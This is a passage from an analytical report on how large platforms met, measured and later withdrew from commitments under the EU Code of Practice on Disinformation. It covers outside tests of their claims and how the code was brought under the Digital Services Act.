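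Fact-checkers' views of the two companies diverged in a similar way. The reviewers rated TikTok partial on all three fact-checking commitments and Meta slightly lower, with two partial ratings and one low. The experts rated Meta's work with fact-checkers good and TikTok's very poor. Many more of them had agreements with Meta, so Meta's rating has a firmer basis. But Mark Zuckerberg announced changes to Meta's fact-checking partnerships in the United States while the survey was under way, so some answers may reflect worry about the future more than experience of early 2024, the period the reports covered.

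The reviewers and the experts mostly agreed about Google and Microsoft, rating Google fairly well and Microsoft badly. Botan and Meyer warn that Microsoft's results should be considered in light of the risks on its services. In 2023 Microsoft reported that fact-checkers had reviewed 252 pieces of content for LinkedIn, while Facebook cited 150,000 articles by its fact-checkers. LinkedIn may have been neglecting the problem, or it may have had much less disinformation to check because people mostly use it for work. The reports do not contain enough information to decide between these explanations.

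The choice of commitments also affects the results. Botan and Meyer left out advertising and fake accounts, but the worst gaps in the 2023 reports were in figures on fake accounts and other manipulation, so their study can't show whether those figures had improved. Its results also can't be converted into the earlier scores, because the two studies used different scales. TikTok still clearly made progress on public data, going from no research tools to some that it described in detail.

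The two studies are also not fully independent of each other. Meyer helped grade the 2023 reports, and both projects grew out of the EDMO network, which includes fact-checking organisations that the platforms have promised to pay. Those organisations have an interest in showing that the platforms do too little. This matters more for the survey ratings than for findings such as a missing country figure, which anyone can confirm in the report.

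### The reports of March 2026

In March 2026 the signatories published their reports for the second half of 2025 on the Transparency Centre website. These were the platforms' first reports since the code came under the DSA. Several answers have the same faults as the 2023 answers, although a few examples cannot show how common the faults still are.

TikTok's *Report March 2026* (2026) opens by saying that TikTok removed more than 98% of the videos worldwide that broke its Integrity and Authenticity policies before anyone reported them. The figure does not separate out the EU, and such a high worldwide average could hide a much lower rate in one of the smaller European languages. It also excludes violations that neither TikTok's systems nor its users noticed, so these do not lower the percentage.

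Meta still combines Facebook and Instagram when it counts the ads it has removed, as it did in its report for the first half of 2024, though the template calls for a separate answer for each service. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, which follows media law for the Council of Europe, Meta reported removing more than 4.4 million ads from the two services in EU countries in those six months. Just over 170,000 of them, or about 4%, had broken its misinformation policy, and most of the removals had nothing to do with the code.

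Companies also still present old work as new, as they did in the Covid-19 reports. The template has a question about what new steps a company has taken under each commitment. For the commitment to set up and maintain the Transparency Centre, Meta's *Report March 2026* (2026) answers "Yes" and explains that Meta helped pay for the site's development, "as mentioned in our baseline report", which came out in early 2023. Commitment 39 was to deliver a first report by January 2023, and Google lists the delivery of its seventh report as its new step. The template is more to blame for this than Google, because it still includes a question about a deadline that passed three years earlier.

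Google also states that it enforces its policies globally, including in every country and language of the European Economic Area. It used a similar sentence in its Covid-19 reports. The statement shows where the policies apply, but an outsider would need enforcement figures for, say, Latvian or Maltese to know what the policies achieve in those languages.

Companies no longer answer some questions because they have withdrawn from the measures concerned. TikTok scored 3 in 2023 on measure 1.1, which is meant to stop advertising from funding disinformation. In its 2026 report, TikTok enters "N/A" for this measure and says that it did not subscribe to it in January 2025, although the same web page lists it among the measures TikTok has signed up to. The code allows signatories to drop measures, and the contradiction may just be a fault in the online form. But readers no longer get information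 that TikTok once provided well.

Other platforms besides TikTok have also cut back. EFCSN's *The Moment of Truth for the Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2025), a review by the European Fact-Checking Standards Network of the reports for late 2024, found that some platforms were formally abandoning commitments they had ignored for years while still presenting themselves as signatories. The network's members stand to gain when platforms keep their promises to fact-checkers, so it is not a neutral judge of the platforms' conduct, but the withdrawals are easy to check in the companies' subscription documents. They also make reports harder to compare over time, since a company could raise its share of complete answers by dropping the measures on which it used to do badly.

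## Testing the reported claims against outside evidence

Without the company's help, outsiders can test whether some of a platform's claims are true and whether its work has had any effect. They can create a situation in which the platform has promised to act, then see whether it does, or they can measure how much disinformation people see.

### Buying fake followers

The platforms' 2023 figures were weakest on fake accounts and other manipulation. Outsiders can test this area fairly cleanly because sellers openly offer fake likes and followers. The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research centre in Riga, has been buying them since 2019 to see how many the platforms remove. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) describes the latest test, which ran from September to November 2025.

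The researchers opened 28 fake accounts on seven platforms and published 126 posts on non-political subjects. They then paid ten sellers about €250 for likes, comments, shares, views and followers, and received roughly 100,000 pieces of engagement from some 30,000 fake accounts. They counted how much of the engagement was still online after four weeks, and how many of the accounts that delivered it still existed after five.

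| Platform | Fake accounts removed | Fake engagement still online |
|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | 96% | 70% |
| X | 82% | 43% |
| YouTube | 55% | 56% |
| Bluesky | 55% | 100% |
| Facebook | 39% | 79% |
| Instagram | 22% | 84% |
| TikTok | 4% | 68% or 83% |

The study gives two different figures for TikTok's remaining engagement, but either would be an improvement on 2024, when almost all of it stayed up. On average, the platforms removed half of the fake accounts, compared with 13% in 2024. That average weights each platform equally and is much higher because of X, which has left the disinformation code, and VKontakte, a Russian network. The four services whose owners are still signatories (YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok) averaged only 30%.

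VKontakte deleted nearly all the fake accounts but left most of their likes and comments in place. A company that did this could truthfully report an excellent record on removing fake accounts while the posts those accounts had promoted still looked popular.

TikTok reported in 2023 that fake accounts were a tiny fraction of its users. The purchase test cannot disprove that, because it does not estimate a platform's total number of fake accounts. But TikTok removed only 4% of the fake accounts in the test, so it may well be missing many others.

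TikTok was also the only platform to discuss the results with the researchers. When they showed it a sample of the manipulated posts, it removed the fake activity from those posts but not from the rest. TikTok would have scored much better on a test that relied on posts it had already seen.

In a separate test, the researchers ran advertisements from fake accounts and bought comments for them. The Instagram ads received more than three times as many fake comments as the researchers had ordered. None appeared on TikTok, which did best on this test although it did worst at removing fake accounts.

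This method's great strength is that the researchers know which engagement is fake, because they paid for it. But they bought cheap, standard packages for harmless posts. A platform might watch posts about an election more closely, and a government's own campaign might be harder to catch than commercial bots. The researchers also treat slow delivery as a sign that a platform is resisting, though the seller may have been slow. The test also does not show whether the fake likes influenced any real person.

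### Looking for political ads on platforms that ban them

In early 2025, Google, Microsoft and TikTok withdrew from all the commitments on political advertising, citing their bans on such ads, according to Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation*. Google's ban was due to start that October, when an EU regulation on political advertising took effect. Google argued that the regulation's broad definitions would make political ads hard to identify reliably at scale. But Google also has to identify political ads to enforce a ban, so the ban does not remove the difficulty.

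Mündges and Park cited earlier studies by the Mozilla Foundation (2021) and Visser and colleagues (2023) that found TikTok's enforcement insufficient. The Mozilla study was about partisan influencers, who can take money for a political message without buying an ad from the platform. Democracy Reporting International, which has signed the code, also found that political actors got around TikTok's rules during elections in Romania.

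Finding a political ad on a service that bans them proves that the ban sometimes fails, but not how often. To work that out, a researcher would need to know how many political ads people had tried to place. Finding none is weak evidence that the ban works, because an advertiser can aim an ad at a small group that doesn't include the researcher. A ban can also make political ads harder to find, since a platform has no reason to label ads as political if it believes it isn't running any.

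Researchers could measure a failure rate by submitting their own political ads and counting how many the platform approved. This would require breaking the platform's rules, and the researchers should cancel the ads before voters saw them. The result would depend on how obviously political the ads were.

The companies could help by publishing how many political ads they remove and how long each had been running, as Democracy Reporting International recommends. TikTok said it would try to keep publishing enforcement figures after leaving the commitments.

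### Timing the response to hate speech

The EU has a separate code on illegal hate speech, which Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube signed in 2016. Unlike the disinformation code, it has had a regular outside test almost from the start. *The role of civil society organisations in co-regulating online hate speech* (Michalon, 2025) explains that campaign groups look for posts they believe to be illegal and report them as ordinary users. If the platform ignores a report, they resubmit it through a channel reserved for trusted organisations. They record whether the platform responds, how quickly, and whether it removes the post.

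The same test would be hard to run on disinformation. When a platform receives a notice about hate speech, it decides whether the post is illegal. Most disinformation is legal, though, and the platforms have not promised to remove all of it.

The latest round, the first since the hate speech code came under the DSA, ran from 3 November to 12 December 2025. Signatories now promise to review at least half of the notices within 24 hours. The European Commission's *First results published under the revised Code of Conduct* (2026) describes the exercise as "mystery shopping". All twelve signatory services agreed to take part, but only five received relevant notices. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published Tiktok's assessment under code of conduct* (2026), 41 organisations in 24 countries sent 3,356 notices. The platforms reviewed 57.7% within a day and removed 60.6%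 of the content.

INACH, the network of anti-hate groups that coordinated the round, published its own figures for more than 2,000 cases (INACH, 2026). These figures do not yet include data from two participating groups.

| Platform | Reviewed within 24 hours | Removed after an ordinary user's notice | Removed after a trusted partner's notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 82% | 39% | 17% |
| TikTok | 77% | 62% | 67% |
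| Facebook | 72% | 60% | 35% |
| X | 55% | 53% | 53% |
| YouTube | 20% | 27% | No data |

On these figures, YouTube fell far short of the promised 50%. Yet the European Commission concluded that the platforms had kept their commitment to review most notices within 24 hours. These conclusions may differ because the two sides counted different cases. Every platform except X considered a significant share of the cases disputed or mistaken, and many of the mistakes came from groups using the wrong reporting channel. TikTok received 362 notices, but only 241 counted as valid. Its official rate of review within 24 hours was about 90%, well above INACH's 77%.

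Many of these exclusions were probably justified. INACH acknowledges that its members used several different channels, which made the results harder to compare. But when a third of the cases are excluded, someone has to check why, especially if the company being tested can influence the decision.

Platforms may review a post quickly and still leave it up. INACH's *digiQ's 2025 Annual Hate Speech Monitoring report* summarises a Slovak group's own monitoring, in which TikTok typically assessed a notice within half an hour but left nearly 80% of the content online. On Facebook, the median wait for notices sent through the DSA's reporting mechanism was 41 days. When expert organisations used their special channels, platforms removed more than 85% of the illegal content. In the official round, the platforms removed none of the reported posts in Maltese, even after the testers supplied translations.

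A low removal rate is not always a failure, because a group may report a post that is offensive but lawful. The exercise also does not show how much hate speech a platform catches or misses when nobody sends a notice.

Companies may also behave better during a test. In the rounds up to 2022, the Commission told them roughly when the test would run but not the exact dates. One campaigner told Michalon that "no one takes sick leave or goes on holidays" in the relevant departments while the test is running. Others thought the companies could recognise a test from the burst of notices. A Commission official conceded the companies probably knew they were being tested, but doubted that this changed how they handled hate speech.

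Campaign groups ran "shadow" exercises outside the official rounds to check whether platforms performed as well at other times. In one project, platforms nearly always removed more of the reported content within 24 hours during official rounds than during the groups' own rounds. Another project, which ran continuously, found that most companies fell well short of their commitments in 2023 and 2024, based on at least 1,700 cases for each platform.

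The countries and posts differed, so this is not a controlled comparison. Those differences could matter a lot. In one exercise, platforms assessed 98% of the reported content in Estonia and Slovakia but 2% in Romania. Companies may also sometimes notice unofficial exercises, since INACH's *Fact sheet No. 10* noted that Facebook and Instagram became more responsive during one. Still, several groups found the same pattern, which is fairly good evidence that the official rounds make the platforms look better than they are, though the size of the effect is unclear.

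### Measuring disinformation itself

None of these tests shows whether people see less disinformation than they used to. The code's structural indicators were meant to measure this. After the signatories strengthened the code in June 2022, they set up a working group, and EDMO proposed indicators covering six areas, including how common disinformation is, who spreads it and who sees it. The platforms offered data that autumn, but it was not good enough to compare them with each other. They then hired TrustLab, a company whose founders had worked on safety at firms including Google and TikTok.

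The Code of Practice on Disinformation's *A Comparative Analysis of the Prevalence and Sources of Disinformation* (2023) reports the results of TrustLab's pilot in Poland, Slovakia and Spain. TrustLab searched six platforms for popular disinformation keywords and collected 6,155 posts. It calculated "discoverability", the share of these posts that contained false or misleading information. Discoverability was 43% on Twitter, 31% on Facebook and 8% on YouTube.

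EDMO's *The first pilot measurement of structural indicators published* pointed out that discoverability was not part of EDMO's proposal. Mündges and Park objected that most people don't search for disinformation but come across it in personalised feeds. A platform could remove falsehoods from its search results and get a better score while its feed kept recommending them. Mündges and Park also considered the pilot too small and the promise to develop structural indicators unfulfilled.

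Meta, YouTube, TikTok and LinkedIn also had a conflict of interest, since they commissioned the study that compared them. They still published unflattering results, including Facebook's, and TrustLab called for better data and agreed definitions. A second study for the same companies, the Code of Practice on Disinformation's *A Comparative Analysis of the Prevalence of Misinformation and Sources of Disinformation* (2024), added France to the countries covered.

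The most ambitious attempt since then is Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026), which covers six platforms in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain. A group of fact-checkers and university researchers did the work, with money from the European Media and Information Fund, to which Google contributes.

The group collected about 3.3 million posts from October 2025 about the war in Ukraine, climate change, health, migration and national politics. It used around 100 keywords in each language. Half were neutral, such as "migrants", and the rest were either ambiguous or typical of false claims. An AI model filtered out irrelevant posts. The group then drew 500 posts for each platform in each country, with a video with a million views 100 times as likely to be selected as one with 10,000. Professional fact-checkers judged the posts. The table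 also includes the spring 2025 results, which Science Feedback's *What our first measurement says about disinformation on major platforms in Europe* summarises.

| Platform | False or misleading, spring 2025 | False or misleading, October 2025 | Including abusive and borderline posts, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 20% | 25% | 43% |
| Facebook | 13% | 15% | 34% |
| YouTube | 8.5% | 12% | 27% |
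| X | 11% | 11% | 32% |
| Instagram | 8% | 8% | 16% |
| LinkedIn | 2% | 1% | 4% |

These results are much closer to what people see than TrustLab's were. In TrustLab's pilot, Twitter's score was about five times YouTube's, but here the two platforms are nearly level. Some of the difference may reflect real changes over two years, but a large part of it is probably due to the change of method.

The figures describe posts on five contested subjects, found with keywords that probably tilted the sample towards falsehoods, so they do not show that a quarter of everything on TikTok is false. Weighting by views reduces the influence of each platform's search function, but posts that the search never returned are still missing. The fact-checking groups involved also have an interest in platforms paying for more fact-checking. Because they used the same method on every platform, the comparisons between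 platforms are more useful than any single percentage.

### Activity and effect

EU DisinfoLab (2026), a campaign group that has long doubted the value of a voluntary code, argued in July that the code never defined success. Counting labels, deleted posts and banned accounts measures how active a platform is. The group would rather know whether the people who spread disinformation are losing reach, revenue and influence. It points out that stopping ten harmful incidents is a great result if ten were going to happen, but much less impressive if a hundred were. It wants clear targets that can be independently verified.

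The Court of Auditors had similarly complained about missing baselines. The purchase tests avoid this problem because the researchers know how many fake likes they bought.

One reply is that nobody has a settled definition of what the platforms should reduce. Science Feedback's figure for TikTok rises from 25% to 43% when it includes abusive posts and posts that support a false story without making a false claim. Researchers also can't tell from a single post whether its author meant to deceive, so both TrustLab and Science Feedback counted honest mistakes along with deliberate lies.

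The other reply is that a platform controls only part of the result. A war or an election can produce many more false posts even if the platform is working harder than before. TikTok made a similar argument about fake engagement, attributing the trends to broader market forces and attackers' changing methods. A fixed target for prevalence could therefore punish a company for events it doesn't control, and might encourage it to delete lawful posts.

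I'd expect these problems to rule out a fixed target long before they ruled out measurement.

Comparing platforms in the same month helps because they all face the same war or election, although their audiences differ. Companies also have more control over some outcomes than others, most clearly revenue, because the platform decides whom it pays. Science Feedback found signs that 81% of eligible YouTube channels with low credibility were earning money, compared with 90% of those with high credibility. On Facebook, the shares were 22% and 51%. Platforms also have more control over labelling, yet only 16.5% of the AI-generated falsehoods in the study carried a visible label.

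The engagement results are harder to interpret. On X, accounts that repeatedly posted falsehoods got about ten times as much engagement per post as credible accounts with a similar following, up from four times in the spring. Science Feedback regards its two rounds of measurement as consistent, but a jump of that size means either X changed a great deal in six months or the measure is unstable.

### Who can get the data

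Buying fake likes and reporting hate speech require no data from the company, so small organisations can do both. Measuring prevalence requires a large sample of posts with their view counts. Checking a company's own count of removals requires its internal records.

Researchers have lost some of their best tools since 2023. Twitter ended free access to its data that year, and in August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, which researchers and journalists had used to follow public posts on Facebook and Instagram. Democracy Reporting International found that all the large platforms withdrew from commitment 27, on data for vetted researchers, in early 2025.

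Over the same period, researchers gained access to TikTok's research interface and, more importantly, a legal right to data under Article 40 of the DSA. Paragraph 12 requires very large platforms to let qualifying researchers use public data on their services, without undue delay, to study systemic risks. Paragraph 4 lets researchers seek non-public data, such as internal records, if a national regulator vets them and their project. This second route became usable only in late October 2025, but it serves much of the purpose of commitment 27, which reduces the damage from the platforms' withdrawal.

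The right to public data has been difficult to use. Science Feedback cited paragraph 12 when it asked all six platforms for a random sample of 200,000 posts per language, in December 2024 and again in October 2025. Only LinkedIn supplied one. TikTok and YouTube gave access to their research interfaces, which took more work to use. The group had to rely on search functions and outside tools for Facebook, Instagram and X. No platform shared non-public data such as payment records, so the figures on who earns money are inferred from outside evidence.

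This uneven access also makes some estimates less reliable than others. LinkedIn had the least disinformation and provided the best data, while the estimates for Facebook and X rest on weaker samples. If either company thinks its figure is too high, it could give the researchers a random sample to check.

The disinformation code is still useful for tracking researchers' access to data, a use the law has not replaced. In early 2025, according to Democracy Reporting International, only the platforms' reports under the code gave figures on how many researchers had applied for public data under Article 40 and how many the companies had turned down.

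## How the code was brought under the Digital Services Act

The disinformation code came under the DSA on 1 July 2025. Signing stayed voluntary, but very large platforms that sign now face yearly audits of their commitments. The Commission can also use the code as a benchmark when it judges whether a platform has done enough about disinformation, but it cannot fine a platform simply for breaking a commitment in the code.

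### What the law requires

Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA require very large platforms to assess the systemic risks of their services, including harm to public debate and elections, and to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures to reduce them. The text that the Council of the EU published for signature in 2022 lists eleven types of measure a platform might take, including changing its recommendation algorithm or advertising system and cooperating with other platforms through a code of conduct.

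This duty is very general, and the law gives little guidance on what counts as a reasonable measure against disinformation. *The EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation* (Jahangir, 2025) quotes Stanislav Matejka, vice-chair of a network of European media regulators, who thinks the code fills this gap by setting out concrete measures.

Under Article 45, codes of conduct are voluntary. The Commission may invite platforms to help write one. The Commission and the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, should aim for clear objectives and indicators, monitor the results and publish their conclusions. If signatories systematically fail to comply, the Commission and the Board "may invite" them to take the necessary action, but the article contains no penalty.

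Article 37 has more force because it requires very large platforms to pay for an independent audit at least once a year, covering both their legal duties and any code commitments they have undertaken. The auditor's opinion is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If it is either of the last two, the auditor adds recommendations, and the platform has a month to adopt a report on how it will carry them out. The platform must also publish the audit within three months of receiving it.

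Recital 104 is an explanatory paragraph in the law's preamble. It helps courts and regulators interpret the articles but creates no duties. Under the recital, complying with a code may count as an appropriate way to reduce a risk. If a platform refuses the Commission's invitation to take part "without proper explanations", the Commission could consider that when deciding whether the platform broke the law. Taking part does not create a presumption that a platform complies with the DSA.

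The consequences for a very large platform therefore depend on what exactly it has done:

| What the platform does | What follows under the DSA | Can the Commission fine it for this alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Declines to sign the code | An unexplained refusal may count against it in a case about its legal duties | No |
| Signs, then breaks a commitment | The auditor can give a negative opinion, and the platform must respond | No |
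| Refuses the audit, or ignores its recommendations without explanation | It breaches Article 37 | Yes |
| Does too little about a systemic risk | It breaches Article 35 | Yes |
| Breaks a commitment that the Commission made binding in a DSA case | It breaches the Commission's decision | Yes |

The Commission can fine a company only if the company acted intentionally or negligently, and the fine cannot exceed 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

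Suppose a platform has promised to label posts that fact-checkers have found false, and then stops. Its auditor can give a negative opinion and recommend that it resume. The platform may reject the recommendation if it explains why and describes any alternative measures it has taken. If the Commission isn't satisfied, it can open a case under Article 35, but it would have to show that the platform's remaining measures were inadequate, and the missing labels would count only as evidence of that. The platform could also withdraw from the labelling measure, which later audits would then not cover.

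### Accounts that call the code binding

The Digital Services Act requires effective measures, but it does not make the code the minimum standard. In practice, a platform with nothing comparable to offer would probably be in a weak position. Some accounts overstate the code's legal force. Democracy Reporting International called it a "legally binding Code of Conduct" in the summary of its early 2025 brief, though it later explained that platforms need not join or accept every commitment. It also wrote that platforms that stay out must show that their own measures are at least as effective as the code's. Stephan Mündges, who helped grade the first reports and now speaks for the European fact-checkers' network, told Jahangir much the same.

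The think tank interface notes that a platform that refuses to join the code does not necessarily break the law, but must explain how it will meet its duties instead and could face proceedings and fines. It asks whether such a code is really voluntary. The question is fair, although in January 2025 the companies evidently felt free to refuse much of the code.

It is also unclear how much of the code a company must accept to benefit from it. Under the European Commission's *Commission endorses the integration of the voluntary Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2025), "full adherence" may count as an appropriate way to reduce risk. Under the looser test in the preamble of the Code of Conduct on Disinformation's *The Code*, a company must sign up to all the measures "relevant and pertinent" to its services, and the company makes the first judgement about which those are. It could therefore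 drop a third of its measures, declare that only the rest are relevant, and claim full adherence. The Commission could disagree, but neither text sets a minimum.

### From Twitter's exit to July 2025

The signatories wrote the 2022 version of the code intending to bring it under the DSA, which mentions it by name in recital 106. Twitter left in May 2023, long before the code came under the DSA. Its only report on the new template had been so poor that little information was lost when it stopped reporting.

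X still has to assess and reduce systemic risks under the DSA. By leaving the disinformation code, it avoided the yearly audit of its commitments and gave up the chance to cite the code as evidence that it was reducing those risks. It remained a signatory of the separate code on hate speech, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission officially integrates Code of Conduct on countering hate speech*. When researchers bought fake engagement in 2025, X removed a larger share of the fake accounts than any service whose owner had stayed in the disinformation code, so leaving the code does not show that a platform performs worse in every respect.

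In October 2024, the remaining signatories asked the Commission and the Board to assess the code (Hermanns, 2025, *Commission and EBDS endorse the integration of the Code of Practice*). Under the code's rules, they could submit revised lists of measures with the request, and the Commission and the Board would base their assessment on the new lists. The Commission published the large platforms' lists on 22 January 2025.

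On 13 February the Commission and the Board each concluded that the code met the conditions in Article 45, which tells them to aim for indicators that measure whether a code achieves its objectives. The code's most important indicators, the structural indicators meant to show whether disinformation was falling, were still unfinished, and the Commission and the Board asked the signatories to implement them. They also asked the signatories to develop the system for responding quickly during elections and crises.

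The change took effect on 1 July, a date the signatories had requested. The European Commission said this timing would let auditors check the code's commitments at the same time as the platforms' other duties under the DSA.

Apart from technical amendments and small changes to the preamble, the code's text stayed as it was in 2022. Auditors therefore had to work with wording that companies had accepted when nobody was going to audit it. The companies mostly withdrew from measures rather than trying to renegotiate the vague parts.

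### What the companies dropped

Democracy Reporting International compared the new lists with those of 2022. It counted 132 measures, including four commitments that it treated as measures. The eleven services signed up to an average of 76.8 measures in 2022 and 52.8 in 2025, a fall of 31%.

| Service | Measures accepted in 2022 | Measures accepted in 2025 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Advertising | 49 | 21 | 57% |
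| Bing | 75 | 33 | 56% |
| LinkedIn | 99 | 47 | 53% |
| Google Advertising | 69 | 42 | 39% |
| TikTok | 114 | 72 | 37% |
| YouTube | 77 | 58 | 25% |
| Google Search | 70 | 55 | 21% |
| Instagram | 113 | 96 | 15% |
| Facebook | 112 | 96 | 14% |
| WhatsApp | 33 | 30 | 9% |
| Messenger | 34 | 31 | 9% |

Microsoft's three services account for 122 of the 264 withdrawals, so the average reflects Microsoft more than Meta. By subject, support for fact-checkers fell most (64%), followed by political advertising (55%) and support for researchers (52%). Every platform withdrew from commitment 27, on data for vetted researchers, although EDMO had already begun work on the independent body meant to vet them.

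The overall 31% fall in accepted measures understates the retreat. In 2022, the average service accepted 77 measures, about 32 of which concerned running the code (its website, task-force and monitoring). Companies kept most of these, but acceptances of the other measures, which cover advertising, fake accounts, users, researchers and fact-checkers, fell by about 44%. Administrative measures now make up more than half of those the average service accepts. These counts are only a rough guide, because a promise to attend task-force meetings counts the same as a promise to pay fact-checkers in every EU country.

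Smaller organisations have continued to join the code. The French climate-information group QuotaClimat joined in October 2026 at the Commission's invitation, according to *QuotaClimat rejoint le Code de conduite sur la désinformation du DSA* (Torrente, 2026). A growing list of signatories is weak evidence of the code's strength if the companies that run the large platforms are promising less.

### The reasons they gave

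LinkedIn withdrew from all the fact-checking measures because it considered them disproportionate to its risk of disinformation. But its own August 2024 risk assessment had rated election misinformation and related risks as "likely" in probability and "critical" in severity, for an overall risk of "high". Democracy Reporting International calls these positions inconsistent.

LinkedIn's risk assessment included working with external fact-checkers among its safeguards. The company was therefore relying on fact-checkers to show that it was managing the risk, while declining to make any commitment about them that an auditor could check. This is a problem for its argument that the code's measures were "not a necessary mitigation in addition to those currently in effect", even if a high risk does not require every possible safeguard.

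LinkedIn probably has less disinformation than Facebook, as Science Feedback's later measurements suggest, but a single post can still do a lot of damage. Democracy Reporting International points to a LinkedIn post that played a significant role in spreading a false claim about the man suspected of killing children at a dance class in England in July 2024. The claim went viral on other platforms before riots broke out.

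Google said it left the fact-checking measures because they were neither "relevant, pertinent, nor practicable" for Search and YouTube. It said it had other tools to help users judge accuracy but did not name them in its subscription document, so nobody could compare them with the measures it had dropped.

LinkedIn also withdrew from commitments on media literacy and safe design. It cited "auditing challenges" and argued that terms such as "critical thinking" were open to interpretation. Democracy Reporting International replies that the code is more specific than the DSA, since each commitment comes with questions to answer and figures to report, such as how many times users saw a company's media literacy materials.

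Both sides have a point. LinkedIn could easily count how often users saw a campaign, but an auditor could not tell from that count whether the campaign had taught critical thinking. In 2023, Instagram described its own privacy settings as media literacy, which shows how broadly a company can interpret the term. But the code lets each company give auditors its own benchmarks for checking compliance, so LinkedIn could have proposed a definition and asked the auditor to use it. The signatories also knew the wording, since they had written it.

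LinkedIn's objection to commitment 20 was weaker. This commitment concerns tools that show the origin and edit history of a picture or video. LinkedIn said it would have to develop such technology rather than use other people's. But the code gives C2PA, an existing industry standard, as an example of a suitable solution.

Google, Microsoft and TikTok cited their bans on political advertising as a reason for leaving commitments in the code. A ban makes some measures pointless, such as labelling the sponsor of an ad the company would not accept. It is a weaker reason for leaving commitments 4 and 5, on a common definition of political advertising and consistent enforcement, because a ban depends on both.

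Even if bans justified every withdrawal from the political advertising commitments, they would explain only a little over a fifth of all withdrawals.

Meta later stopped political ads in the EU as well, on 6 October 2025. In *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025), the company blamed "unworkable requirements and legal uncertainties" in the EU's new regulation on political advertising. EU DisinfoLab's *Disinfo Update* (2026) of 4 November reported that a Romanian group, Funky Citizens, had since found 437 ads with political content on Romanian Facebook pages, only 21 of which carried a political label. Some may be borderline cases, since Meta and Funky Citizens may not agree on what is political. Still, the finding supports the argument for reporting on how platforms enforce such bans.

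Microsoft Advertising withdrew from commitments to devote enough money and staff to the code and to report yearly on its progress. It also withdrew from a measure that lets outside auditors verify its reports and its enforcement of ad policies. These measures would apply equally well to almost any service, so it is hard to see why they would be irrelevant to an advertising business.

### TikTok's condition

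TikTok kept some of its fact-checking commitments, including the one on funding fact-checkers, on the condition that other signatories with similar services did the same. Agence Europe's *Major platforms scale back their fact-checking commitments* quotes this condition and the other companies' reasons.

A reasonable argument for such a condition is that fact-checking costs money and annoys users whose posts get labels, so a platform that pays for it alone may fear losing ground to rivals. If each company promises to continue as long as the others do, they can all keep fact-checking without putting themselves at a disadvantage.

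The same condition also makes the promises fragile, because one company's withdrawal could lead to another's. Meta kept most of its fact-checking measures but said it would continue to assess whether they should apply to Facebook and Instagram. If Meta leaves, TikTok can leave without breaking its commitment, and Democracy Reporting International expects that it would.

TikTok could arguably have invoked the condition immediately, because YouTube, which also shows short videos chosen by an algorithm, had dropped every fact-checking measure in the same round. But the condition did not make clear whether YouTube counted as a "similar" service. That is a problem for an auditor, who has to know whether a commitment is in force before checking whether the company kept it. AI developers have put comparable conditions about their rivals into some safety frameworks.

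### Did the companies flee the audits?

The companies may have been willing to make commitments only while nobody was going to check them. The timing of the withdrawals fits, because the companies revised their lists as part of the request that would make the commitments auditable. LinkedIn gave auditing difficulties as a reason.

The more charitable reading is that companies had signed up to too much in 2022, when an unsuitable promise had few consequences for them, and now retained the commitments that suited their services and that they could prove they were meeting. This is plausible for Bing's withdrawal from many of the measures on fake accounts and manipulation, since a search engine has no followers or likes to fake. It is also plausible for commitment 27, because the independent body did not yet exist and the DSA was creating a legal route to the same data. Platforms that dropped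 commitments they had long ignored at least stopped the public from relying on them.

But companies also gave up promises on which they had a good record, which suggests they were not mainly keeping what they could prove. Google withdrew from all the fact-checking measures within months of the period for which Botan and Meyer rated that work highly. TikTok, by its own account, withdrew from the measure on advertising money for which its 2023 report had earned the top score.

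Politics may explain some of the cuts. Mark Zuckerberg announced the end of Meta's fact-checking programme in the United States on 7 January 2025, two weeks before the Commission published the lists. Democracy Reporting International expected the incoming US administration to press for weaker digital rules in Europe. Fact-checking had become unpopular with people whose goodwill the companies wanted, and it was the area they cut most. The companies might have made some of these cuts even without the prospect of audits.

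The companies also accepted yearly audits under the hate speech code that winter, and Agence Europe thought it paradoxical that they embraced that code while retreating from the disinformation code. This is some evidence against the idea that they would refuse any audited commitment. However, the law already required them to deal with illegal hate speech, so the hate speech code added less to their existing duties.

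The second comparison is within Meta. Facebook and Instagram dropped about 15% of their measures, while WhatsApp and Messenger, which Democracy Reporting International says are in principle outside the DSA's scope, dropped 9%. This is the direction one would expect if audits led platforms to drop measures. But the difference is small, and the messaging apps had far fewer measures to drop.

The charitable reading probably explains much of what the search engines did, but it doesn't explain why Microsoft Advertising withdrew from outside checks or why Google dropped commitments on work it was doing well. A company may be willing to do something but not to promise it, because a promise makes it harder to stop. The audits made stopping harder still, and the code let companies respond by dropping commitments.

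A list of 53 audited measures could be worth more than a list of 77 unaudited ones, though that depends largely on which measures remain and how strict the auditors are. The law gives the Commission little direct control over which measures companies keep. Recital 104 covers a platform that refuses to take part without explanation, but does not address one that stays and drops half of its measures. Companies did have to give reasons for their choices, and even poor reasons are useful because outsiders can compare them with a company's risk assessment, which is how LinkedIn's high rating for election risk became an embarrassment.

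### Meta's fact-checkers in the EU

As of early December 2026, Meta still appears to use professional fact-checkers in the EU and has announced no date for replacing them. Elsewhere it is moving away from them. In the United States it switched to Community Notes, in which users write corrections and the system publishes those that other users rate as helpful. EU DisinfoLab's *Disinfo Update* of 30 September 2026 reports that Meta had begun testing the notes in 16 Latin American countries.

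The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, asked the company not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes, according to Geo News' *Oversight Board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026). The notes may also reach too few posts. EU DisinfoLab cites an analysis by the publication Indicator that found them on 3% of flagged Instagram posts, compared with 20.5% on X.

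If Meta made the same change in the EU, it would first have to discuss a revised list of measures with the task-force and give its reasons, but it would not need anyone's permission. It would still have to reduce the risk of disinformation effectively, and Mündges argued to Jahangir that it would have to demonstrate that Community Notes work. The Commission could ask Meta for that evidence and investigate if it was poor. But to fine Meta, the Commission would have to establish that the company's measures fell short of Article 35, and a low share of posts with notes would be only part of the evidence it needed.

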